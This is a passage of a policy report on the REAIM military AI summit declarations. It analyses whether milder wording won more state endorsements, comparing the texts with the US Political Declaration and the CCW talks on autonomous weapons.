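# Should REAIM military AI declarations accept weaker language to win more endorsing states?

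## The Hague, 2023: a mild text that both the United States and China endorsed

Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Companies, universities and campaign groups take part alongside governments. Each summit has ended with a legally non-binding declaration that governments may endorse. These are the Call to Action from The Hague, the Blueprint for Action from Seoul, and Pathways to Action from A Coruña.

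The hosts who draft these declarations may win over more governments with mild wording, including rivals who agree on little else, but they ask less of each one. The Call to Action is the best single example in favor of this approach, because its text is mild and both the United States and China endorsed it.

### Why the Dutch started it, and why outside the UN

The tension between wide support and strong terms predates REAIM. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) asked the government to push for binding international rules on new weapons capable of mass destruction. They wanted a treaty that was as widely supported and as far-reaching as possible, but did not say which aim should take priority if the two conflicted.

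In a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), Dutch foreign minister Ben Knapen announced that the government would hold a conference on AI. He wrote that agreements on military AI would be more effective the wider their support, so the Netherlands would look beyond its usual like-minded partners.

The UN already had a forum for one part of the subject: autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A group of government experts had been discussing them since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but got little closer to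 a ban.

The CCW's mandate also covers only weapons, while armies use AI for much else. Shortly before the summit, Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) that AI would largely determine the quality of data analysis, decision support and surveillance. A system that ranks possible targets for a commander fits that description even if a person fires every shot. REAIM provided a forum for discussing these wider uses without the limits of the CCW's mandate or its consensus rule.

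The Dutch did not mean to replace the CCW, though. In an earlier letter, the foreign and defence ministers had ruled out using the conference to reach decisions on autonomous weapons (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2022). Some of the gaps in the Call to Action therefore exist because the hosts had assigned those issues elsewhere, rather than because they made concessions to win endorsements.

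South Korea joined when the Dutch approached it. About 2,000 people attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). Most of the programme was open, with panels, workshops and a hall where companies showed their products. The Call to Action came out of a closed meeting of government representatives, many of them ministers, on the second day. Most of its wording predated that meeting. The Dutch had been consulting a group of governments from every region for a year and a half, and 17 of them were already discussing possible outcomes by July 2022.

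### What endorsing means, and what "weak" and "broad" can mean

A government endorses a REAIM text by stating publicly that it supports it. Parliaments do not ratify the text and courts cannot enforce it, although news reports often say that countries "signed" it. A government that changes its mind need not withdraw, because it can decline to endorse the next text.

Endorsement can still have value. Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) argues that a binding agreement on military AI may never come, in which case restraint may depend on processes like REAIM making certain conduct unacceptable. On this view, an endorsement matters to the extent that other governments can later hold the endorser to it, which depends heavily on the wording.

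No REAIM declaration has legal force, but a declaration can also be weak in other ways. Its terms may be so loose that almost any practice satisfies them. It may avoid the matters that governments guard most closely, such as nuclear weapons or who decides to open fire. Or it may not provide for reports, deadlines or checks. A voluntary declaration could still be precise, deal with nuclear weapons and require a yearly report. When a host softens a draft to keep a hesitant government, it therefore matters a great deal whether the host gives up precision, sensitive subjects or follow-up.

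"Broad" is ambiguous too. It can mean that many states endorsed a declaration or that the leading military powers did. Fifty endorsements from states with hardly any military AI would be broad only in the first sense, and would cover very little of the technology.

### What the governments agreed to

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* has 25 numbered paragraphs. Seven begin with "We recognise" and four with "We invite". Paragraph 6 comes closest to a promise about military conduct, saying that endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". In paragraph 17 they also commit to continuing the dialogue.

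Paragraph 6 deals with accountability, meaning who answers for a decision afterwards. It does not require that a person make the decision or be able to stop it. A commander could launch a weapon that picks its own targets, accept responsibility for the results, and still comply with the paragraph.

In paragraph 12, endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight", bearing in mind that people have limited time and capacity. The text does not define "appropriate". The remark about human limits could be a reason to design oversight that a tired operator can really exercise, or a reason to expect less of the operator.

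In paragraph 19, endorsers invite states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for responsible military AI. This is the most practical item in the text, but it has no minimum content, no deadline and no request to publish the result. A government with a two-page strategy has met it, and arguably so has a government with no strategy, because endorsers only commit to inviting states to develop one.

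The Call to Action's omissions are larger. It never uses the word "weapon", and it does not address nuclear weapons, although the summit programme included AI in nuclear command and control. Endorsers do not commit to keeping human control over the use of force, to carrying out legal reviews (the checks by which a state determines whether a new weapon would break international law), or to reporting on anything. The text is weak on force, precision, sensitive subjects and follow-up.

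The Call to Action is also only partly about restraint. In paragraph 8, endorsers accept that adopting AI too slowly may leave a military at a disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause unintended harm. The hosts believed both points, and Ollongren used the summit to praise what AI would do for the armed forces. A defence ministry could endorse the text without slowing any of its programmes.

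The Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) called the text "modest", and the Stop Killer Robots campaign called its commitments weak. The United States presented its own, more specific Political Declaration at the same summit.

### Fifty-seven endorsements

Sources disagree about how many governments endorsed the text. This report uses 57, the number of entries (including Palestine) on the list published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), which is dated 16 February 2023, the summit's final day. Just Security gave the same total a month later.

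The higher figure comes from the summit itself, where Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, told delegates that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the text. Reuters reported that number the next day. Hoekstra gave no breakdown and may have been counting governments whose formal approval never arrived. Dutch officials soon lowered the figure to "more than 50", and Brekelmans (2026), in *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, still spoke of "over 50 countries". A count of 57 is consistent with "more than 50" and also rounds up to "about 60".

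The list looks broad in either sense. It includes the United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and states as different as Japan, Rwanda, Iraq and Zimbabwe. But 27 of the 57 belonged to NATO, whose members had all agreed in 2021 to principles on the responsible use of AI, so the Call to Action added almost nothing for them. The other 30 endorsements are the interesting ones, especially China's.

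Russia, the fifth permanent member, is absent because the hosts did not invite it, so its absence is not evidence of what wording it would accept.

The states that attended but did not endorse are more informative. Eighty governments sent delegations, so if every endorser attended, about 23 governments declined to endorse a text that demanded very little. India, Brazil and South Africa were among them. TechSpot reported that Israel also attended without endorsing and that Ukraine did not attend, but it called Israel the only holdout, which contradicts the Dutch list of endorsers. Austria is not on that list either.

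The mild text did not win over every state, and its mildness may have put some off. Austria, Brazil and South Africa wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and Just Security considered it an open question whether such states saw REAIM as a help or a threat to that aim. If they saw it as a threat, softer wording would have made them less likely to endorse. The evidence is mixed, however. Brazil, Chile and Mexico had jointly proposed elements of a framework on autonomous weapons in 2021, but of the three, only Chile endorsed the Call to Action.

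### Why China could say yes

China's ambassador, Tan Jian, led its delegation. According to CGTN (2023), the Chinese state broadcaster, he spoke against any pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and wanted governments to deal with the subject at the United Nations. The South China Morning Post had earlier reported that Li Song, China's arms control ambassador, made both points in much the same language when he presented a position paper on military AI to a CCW conference. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, Tan mentioned that paper and a second one on AI ethics.

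Given those positions, China had little to object to in the Call to Action. It had already called on states to respect humanitarian law and ethical norms in military AI. The Call to Action left each government to write its own national framework, did not ask states to disclose military systems, and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons. It also mentioned multilateral discussion and developing countries sharing in the technology's benefits, both familiar Chinese themes.

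China also gave something up, since the text omits the phrase about absolute military advantage, which Washington could hardly have accepted. Endorsers instead recognise that slow adoption brings a military disadvantage. Both powers could endorse the text probably in large part because it leaves out what each most wanted to say about the other. For the same reason, their endorsements record very little agreement between them.

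### The hosts' argument, and how to test it

Hoekstra had defended the inclusive approach in parliament four months before the summit, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022). Two members of parliament, Salima Belhaj and Jasper van Dijk, pressed him to start a treaty on autonomous weapons with whichever states were willing. They argued that talks in the CCW had gone on for years without result, and that existing treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were worth having even though some countries ignored them. Hoekstra replied that a ban among a small group would not be effective, and that a ban makes sense only if nearly every country subscribes to it and others can verify that it is kept. He also said the conference would not come anywhere near solving the problem.

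His ministry applied the same reasoning to military AI as a whole. An internal memo, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), says that binding agreements are only useful if enough countries support them, and describes the Call to Action as a first step. In June the foreign and defence ministers told parliament that the endorsers included "the two most important players", the United States and China (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2023). They wrote that this achieved the aim of starting a broad global dialogue, which they considered essential for any effective international regulation later. They planned regional training for officials, more consultations, and an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, to advise on rules.

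The argument is partly reasonable, because governments that do not yet understand a technology are unlikely to agree on limits to it, and in paragraph 3 of the Call to Action they admitted that they did not. Final rules need wide support, but that does not show that starting with a widely endorsed, undemanding text leads to them. Governments that join because the text requires little of them may leave when the requirements grow, and China did decline to endorse the Seoul text in 2024, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.

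The strongest evidence that the mild text succeeded would be the same governments, particularly China and the United States, later endorsing firmer wording. Holdouts such as India or Brazil endorsing the text would also help, as would national frameworks that governments wrote because of the Call to Action. Such frameworks are hard to find because nobody has to report them, and the obvious candidates do not qualify. The Pentagon, for example, adopted its ethical principles for AI in 2020, three years before the Call to Action.

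In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), ministers credit the Netherlands and South Korea with the first UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, adopted by a large majority in 2024, and with a second in 2025 that set up three days of informal talks in Geneva. This is decent evidence that REAIM's founders got the subject onto the UN agenda. It is weaker evidence that the mild text helped, because the two governments could have tabled a resolution without first collecting 57 endorsements. The ministers also wrote that diverging geopolitical interests limit the prospects for international norms.

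## 2023 to 2026: two demands for firmer commitments, from Washington and from treaty campaigners

On 16 February 2023, the last day of the Hague summit, the US State Department released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. Like the Call to Action, it was voluntary, but it was much more specific about what armed forces should do. The hosts presented the two texts as complementary, with Hoekstra telling delegates that the United States had "already responded to our call to action". Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons considered both inadequate because neither was binding.

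### How much firmer the US text was

The February version had twelve points, which appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. After negotiating with other governments, the State Department launched a revised version in November with ten measures and six further commitments. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, under *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023).

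| Subject | Call to Action, February 2023 | US text, February 2023 | US text, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | No mention | An example of "effective steps" to keep use lawful | An example of "appropriate steps" to keep use lawful |
| Senior officials | No mention | Should oversee all high-consequence systems | Should "effectively and appropriately" oversee high-consequence systems |
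| Testing | A warning against adopting AI without enough of it | Rigorous, over a system's whole life | The same |
| Switching systems off | No mention | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | An example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Human role | Humans stay responsible and accountable, with "human oversight" | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
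| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in decisions on use | No mention |
| Publication | No request | Publish national principles | Release "appropriate information" on implementation |
| Exports | No mention | Discuss how the practices apply to exports | No mention |

A defence ministry following the US text would have to test each system throughout its life, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest ones, train operators, and keep documentation that its own staff could audit. Unlike the Call to Action, the November version also has endorsers state that they "will" implement the measures and release information about how they do so.

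In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) read the revised declaration as covering payroll, recruitment and intelligence software as well as weapons, and as calling for stricter testing where a failure would do more harm. Steene helped to develop the revised version at the Pentagon.

The commentary also shows how much discretion endorsers keep. Legal reviews are only an example of an appropriate step, and training soldiers in the law of war could be another. States have to make the documentation available to their own defence personnel but need not share it with outsiders. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what that means. Endorsers have no deadline or format for the information they release, and nobody checks it.

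For the United States and its allies, the declaration mostly described existing policy. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces it to principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. Its measures would be demanding only for governments that lacked such rules and tried to follow the declaration.

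### What Washington dropped

Under the February text, states "should maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. That sentence was gone by November. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of the governments that endorsed the revised text feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so the explanation rests on one source. The explanation is plausible, since Austria, Ireland and Malta, all parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the revised text.

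If Depp is right, Washington weakened the text to satisfy governments that wanted more nuclear restraint. The practical loss was small because the United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge in a joint statement, and no other nuclear power endorsed the declaration. The sentence would have mattered most for five of those non-endorsers: China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. The hosts in Seoul put a similar clause into the Blueprint for Action in 2024.

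Depp considers the other changes he discusses either improvements or "exceedingly minor". Some did make the text firmer. Documentation now had to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable, and training had to address automation bias, operators' tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. But he does not discuss the loss of "appropriate levels of human judgment", of the request to publish national principles, or of the mention of exports. Deactivation also went from a feature states should design into their systems to one example of a safeguard. Those changes gave endorsers more freedom on matters campaigners care about a great deal.

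### Fifty-eight endorsements, without China

Washington had announced no endorsers by 30 October 2023, more than eight months after releasing the first text of its declaration. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists 45 governments besides the United States, making 46 by the formal launch in mid-November. The total reached 54 by March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), and 58 by the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun.

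This is weaker evidence that softer wording wins endorsements than it looks, because Washington changed more than the wording. It wrote the February text without partners, then spent months lobbying governments and letting them edit it. A government may endorse a text because it helped write it, even if the result is no milder. Removing the nuclear clause probably helped win endorsements, but the evidence does not isolate the effect of the other concessions.

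The US declaration had 58 endorsers, about as many as REAIM's Call to Action (57) and Blueprint for Action (63). US allies made up a larger share of its endorsers, with NATO members accounting for 29 of the first 46, compared with 27 of the 57 that endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. The other 17 included Japan, Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and Libya. Norway, a NATO member, had not endorsed the US declaration as of March 2024.

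The important difference was that China endorsed the Call to Action but not the US text. A specific declaration written in Washington would have been hard for China to endorse whatever its measures, so wording alone cannot explain China's absence. Depp argued that a declaration changes little if only governments that already agree endorse it, and wanted the United States to court undecided governments in Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia.

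Firmer texts do not always lose support. Austria was not on the Hague list and wants binding law on autonomous weapons, yet it endorsed the US text and agreed to lead part of the follow-up. Its reasons for treating the two texts differently may have had little to do with how specific they were, but the US text's longer list of measures did not deter it.

The follow-up began in March 2024, when 46 endorsers and 14 observer governments met near Washington for two days. They set up three working groups. The United States and Bahrain took testing, well-defined uses and safeguards, including ways to shut systems off. Canada and Portugal took training and documentation, and Austria took legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper". Pentagon staff showed other governments the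 online toolkit they use to apply AI principles to projects. REAIM's declarations came with nothing this practical at the time.

Washington has since suspended the effort, as Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported in mid-2026. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* had already suggested in February of that year that REAIM take over some of the effort's training and support for other governments. The endorsers' pledges remain, but the more demanding text depended on one sponsor, a weakness its wording could not fix. REAIM is less exposed to that risk because it has changed hosts with each summit.

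### The campaigners' case against voluntary texts

Stop Killer Robots judged the US declaration more harshly than the vaguer Call to Action. It described the Call to Action as "vague and incoherent", according to Gizmodo's *Stop Killer Robot calls the Pentagon’s directive ‘the most backwards position’*. Ousman Noor, then with the campaign, called the US text the "most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and said it was worse than what US diplomats were proposing at the UN.

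This ranking makes sense if the campaign judges texts by whether they help or hinder a treaty. A campaign official described the US declaration as an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty, and a detailed voluntary text is a more convincing substitute than a vague one. REAIM's hosts should therefore not expect firmer wording to satisfy these critics.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) likewise objected that neither the Hague nor the Seoul declaration contained legally binding rules, and told leaders at A Coruña that the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected from the summit were not enough. The campaign was still describing the A Coruña text as an expected outcome, so it was objecting to the kind of document rather than its wording.

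In their *Open letter* (2023), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and eight other organisations, including the British group Article 36, went further and asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on developing military AI. They thought the summit's talk of innovation distracted from the harm such systems would do, especially to marginalised communities.

The basic objection to voluntary texts is that nothing stops states from violating them. Michael Klare raised it on the day the US text appeared, in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023). He said any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them, and then "violate them with impunity". He is right about formal penalties, and this explains why campaigners worry about governments using an endorsement as cover. But the objection applies better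 to the US text than to the Call to Action, which is so loose that a government would struggle to violate it. If a voluntary text is specific enough, critics can at least show that a government has broken its word.

Campaigners also argue that voluntary texts draw effort away from a treaty. Shannon Bugos, also of the Arms Control Association, said the US proposal was a response to growing support for a ban in the CCW. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in 2026 that the United States offers voluntary guidelines whenever it wants to protect a military advantage, as it had on cyber operations and space.

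They may well be right about the motive, since the United States openly opposes a binding agreement. The effect on other governments is harder to find. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), 42 members of the CCW said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. At least 19 of them, including France, Germany and Spain, had endorsed the US declaration, so endorsing it did not stop them from asking for negotiations. However, the statement left open whether the instrument should be binding, and these 19 might have pushed harder without a voluntary alternative.

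Defenders of REAIM have a good reply, which is that its declarations cover more than a treaty on autonomous weapons would. According to The Washington Post, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If officers approved each strike, such a treaty would not cover that software, but REAIM's declarations do. Stop Killer Robots accepts that uses beyond autonomous weapons need attention, but wants governments to prevent unacceptable practices as well as discuss them.

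The other reply is that REAIM reaches governments that reject a treaty. Horowitz and Kahn describe it as a bridge between UN diplomats, who often focus on restrictions, and armed forces that are already adopting AI. This argument was strong in 2023, when the United States and China both endorsed, but it is weaker after A Coruña, where neither did.

### How consensus weakened the treaty talks

The treaty route also has a problem with dilution. The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by then. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft as talks went on.

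Some governments wanted "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon, while others thought the necessary human role depended on the circumstances. The chair proposed "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in the draft. Most governments had accepted this wording by 2025, but disagreements remained. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires such control, the United States considered it only useful guidance, and India and Israel had doubts about the term.

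The group's final session, in September 2026, ended in a dispute over deleted safeguards. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. The newspaper report says that US and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the draft in the last 15 hours of negotiations. They removed wording that weapons must operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, provisions on ethics, and a requirement for human review before an attack on targets chosen by AI. Each country brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

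The Post also noted that the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's own 2023 policy, which President Trump had ordered the department to revise in June. If the report is accurate, US diplomats opposed provisions similar to rules their own armed forces were still supposed to follow. The February 2023 US declaration had also asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment". That declaration was voluntary, and it did not prevent Washington's position from changing substantially over the next three and a half years.

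A consensus rule invites this kind of bargaining because members can agree on a text only by removing whatever the most reluctant government refuses to accept, and that government need not promise anything in return. In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who noted in 2023 that many delegations gave priority to human control, then said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Just Security suggests that major military powers prefer to keep the subject in the CCW because they can block outcomes they dislike there.

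The CCW's members met in November 2026 to decide their next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Stop Killer Robots called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that it could be seen as falling short.

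The campaigners' preferred route has so far produced neither a treaty nor an agreement to negotiate one. This does not make REAIM's declarations stronger, but it weakens the claim that they are holding back a treaty that would otherwise be close. Russia and the United States could obstruct the CCW without REAIM's help.

REAIM's hosts can also keep a sentence that a government objects to and let that government decline to endorse the declaration. The CCW's chair lacks this option, and refusing to soften a text there may mean having no text at all. REAIM hosts who choose to soften a declaration should therefore be able to say which endorsements they expect in return.

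The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can veto a resolution. It adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025, all sponsored by Austria and other governments, and the 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York that 96 states attended. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is well over twice the number that has endorsed any REAIM text, but the vote did not change the outcome in Geneva a month later.

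These resolutions have been mild too. The 2025 one urged the CCW's members to finish their work but did not start negotiations elsewhere. A majority could start them, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or willing governments could negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 2025 most states still preferred to keep the talks in the CCW. Those that want binding rules must now choose between waiting until 2028 and negotiating a treaty that the United States and Russia would probably not join.

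## Seoul, 2024: a more specific text that China did not endorse

South Korea hosted the Seoul summit on 9 and 10 September 2024 with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The summit's declaration, the Blueprint for Action, covers several subjects that the Call to Action avoided. The United States endorsed it and China did not. There is less evidence than the headlines suggested that the firmer wording drove China away. If it did, Seoul is a direct example of a stronger text losing an endorsement.

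### What the Blueprint added

The full text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), has 20 paragraphs. The most sensitive addition is the nuclear clause in paragraph 5, which calls for "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the clause well beyond the launch order, to include software that analyses radar or satellite data for signs of an attack, because leaders would base their decision on its warnings. But the text does not define "human control and involvement", so one officer glancing at the software's output might be enough.

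The clause closely follows the sentence that Washington dropped from its own declaration in 2023. The Seoul version adds the phrase "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This looks like a response to the governments that, by Depp's account, feared legitimizing nuclear weapons. If so, the hosts dealt with the objection by adding the phrase rather than cutting the clause.

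On conventional weapons, paragraph 9(e) calls for "appropriate human involvement" and for measures that "relate to human judgement and control" when armed forces use force. This goes cautiously beyond the Call to Action's wording on accountability, since a training course on human judgement would arguably count as such a measure. Paragraph 9(f) may be harder to satisfy, because under it relevant personnel should be able to adequately understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs. That would be difficult for an officer using a system that ranks targets by methods its own designers cannot fully explain.

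Paragraph 11 encourages states to develop legal review procedures and confidence-building measures, such as sharing information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other. Many states already have a stronger duty on legal reviews because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges them to review new weapons, as Manoj Harjani notes in an RSIS commentary. But the protocol does not specify how, and general-purpose software is harder to review than a missile. Procedures written for AI could therefore be useful even to states that already review their weapons.

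Paragraph 19 acknowledges other work on the subject, including the CCW talks, the UN's disarmament bodies and the US-led Political Declaration. It commits endorsers only to treating these efforts as complementary, but it helps explain China's decision not to endorse the text.

### Where it stayed soft

All 20 paragraphs follow the words "we invite all stakeholders", a group that includes companies and universities as well as states. Only three paragraphs use the word "commit". The commitment in paragraph 10 is to "engaging in further discussions and to promoting dialogue on developing measures", in paragraph 16 to cooperating on training and expertise, and in paragraph 20 to continuing the dialogue. Paragraph 10 lists testing protocols, national oversight and continuous monitoring only as topics for those discussions. None of these commitments is as strong as the US declaration's pledge to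 implement its measures.

The Blueprint says that risks "need to be identified, assessed and addressed" but does not specify any kind of assessment, and it encourages confidence-building measures without describing one. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the text more generously. According to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, he said it laid out what kind of risk assessments governments should make and how they could take confidence-building measures.

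Paragraph 12 states that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and innovation and does not hamper them, which is a further reassurance to armed forces. Rigorous testing requirements would sometimes delay a system, so a government could cite this paragraph to oppose them. But the hosts may not have included it to placate anyone. According to Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), Brekelmans told the ministers in Seoul that failing to deploy an AI system can also have serious consequences.

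The Blueprint was therefore firmer than the Call to Action mainly in the subjects it covered. It was only somewhat more precise, and its follow-up provisions were hardly stronger, with no reporting, deadlines or checks.

### Sixty-one endorsements and no public list

The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) gives the number of endorsing states as 61, while some news reports said 60. The total of 63 mentioned earlier probably includes governments that joined later, since the text remained open for endorsement.

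Participants came from 96 countries, which would mean 35 did not endorse the text, but most reports put the number at about 30. The gap is probably because some of the 96 countries sent only researchers or company staff. The ministry counted "over 90 states" at the ministerial meeting, and Lee's figure of roughly 30 covers only countries that sent a government representative.

The hosts did not invite Russia, according to Fortune and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), so the Japan Times was wrong to list it among the participants that refused to back the text. India and Israel attended but did not endorse the text, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024).

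The Dutch published the names of the 2023 endorsers, but no official list for Seoul appears to be public. South Korea's announcement names no endorsers, although the ministry gave reporters nine: South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine. The hosts' strategy is hard to judge without a full list, because there is no way to tell how many of the 57 governments from The Hague endorsed again, or whether the new phrase on nuclear disarmament persuaded countries such as Austria to endorse.

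Endorsements rose from 57 to 61 even though the wording was firmer, but more governments attended, so the share that endorsed fell from about 71% to about two-thirds. The hosts had also worked harder for support, holding regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and a virtual one for Europe and North America. Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2024) said that 15 countries joined the Asian round, including China and India. Neither endorsed the resulting text, and of the ten members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had done so by January 2025.

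In Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), Brianna Rosen, who chaired a panel at the summit, called the text's principles the "lowest common denominator" and found it disappointing that some 30 governments still did not endorse them. She inferred that the idea of "responsible AI" remains contested, with democracies taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian states. That division does not fit the record well, since India and Israel are democracies and did not endorse the text, while China had endorsed similar principles in The Hague. Governments also have to accept or decline the text as a whole, so a government could have declined because of one paragraph even if it had no objection to the other 19.

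### Why China declined

China sent a delegation to the summit, led by Ma Shengkun, which took part in the ministerial meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Experts invited by CISS (2024), a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also attended at South Korea's invitation and ran their own session on military AI. Rosen reports that Chinese representatives privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

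China's foreign ministry has given no reason for declining to endorse the Blueprint. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), shows that a Chinese broadcaster asked Mao to share details of China's attendance and that nobody asked about the Blueprint. Fox News (2024) wrote that she spoke after being "pressed for details", which makes the exchange sound more forceful than it was. Mao pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had put forward in October 2023, and said that China would remain "open and constructive".

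Every explanation of the refusal is therefore an inference. China had endorsed the Call to Action 19 months earlier, so a good explanation should identify something that changed in between.

Two common explanations do little to explain why China endorsed the 2023 text in The Hague but not the 2024 text in Seoul. The first is that US allies ran the Seoul summit. South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain are all US treaty allies, but South Korea and the Netherlands had also run the summit in The Hague. The second is military rivalry. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports that some observers think China wants to adopt military AI as fast as the United States does, and notes that US limits on chip exports make Beijing wary of frameworks that could hold it back. But that rivalry existed in 2023 too, and a text that commits endorsers mostly to further discussion would hardly slow China down.

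China had less reason to support someone else's process in September 2024 than in February 2023. It now had its own initiative to promote, and in July the UN General Assembly had adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, made a broader argument to Fox News, that China is wary of any international agreement it did not help to design. That is less convincing because China had not designed the 2023 Call to Action either, and in 2024 it at least had the Asian consultations.

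This also makes paragraph 19 awkward for China, which would have had to endorse a document that names the US declaration but not China's own initiative. South Korean officials said the Blueprint covered much the same ground as the US declaration, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*. If the omission was an obstacle, the hosts could have named both initiatives or neither without weakening the text's provisions for armed forces. There is no public evidence that China requested this.

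China may also have objected to paragraph 6, though this too is conjecture. The paragraph calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". Beijing could have read that as support for US export controls, although the paragraph also says such measures should not undermine equitable access to civilian AI.

### Was it the nuclear clause?

Fortune's headline said that China had refused to "ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons", and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) described the decision similarly. The nuclear clause was new, which is consistent with it being the reason China did not endorse the text. China's later conduct gives some indication of how strongly it objected.

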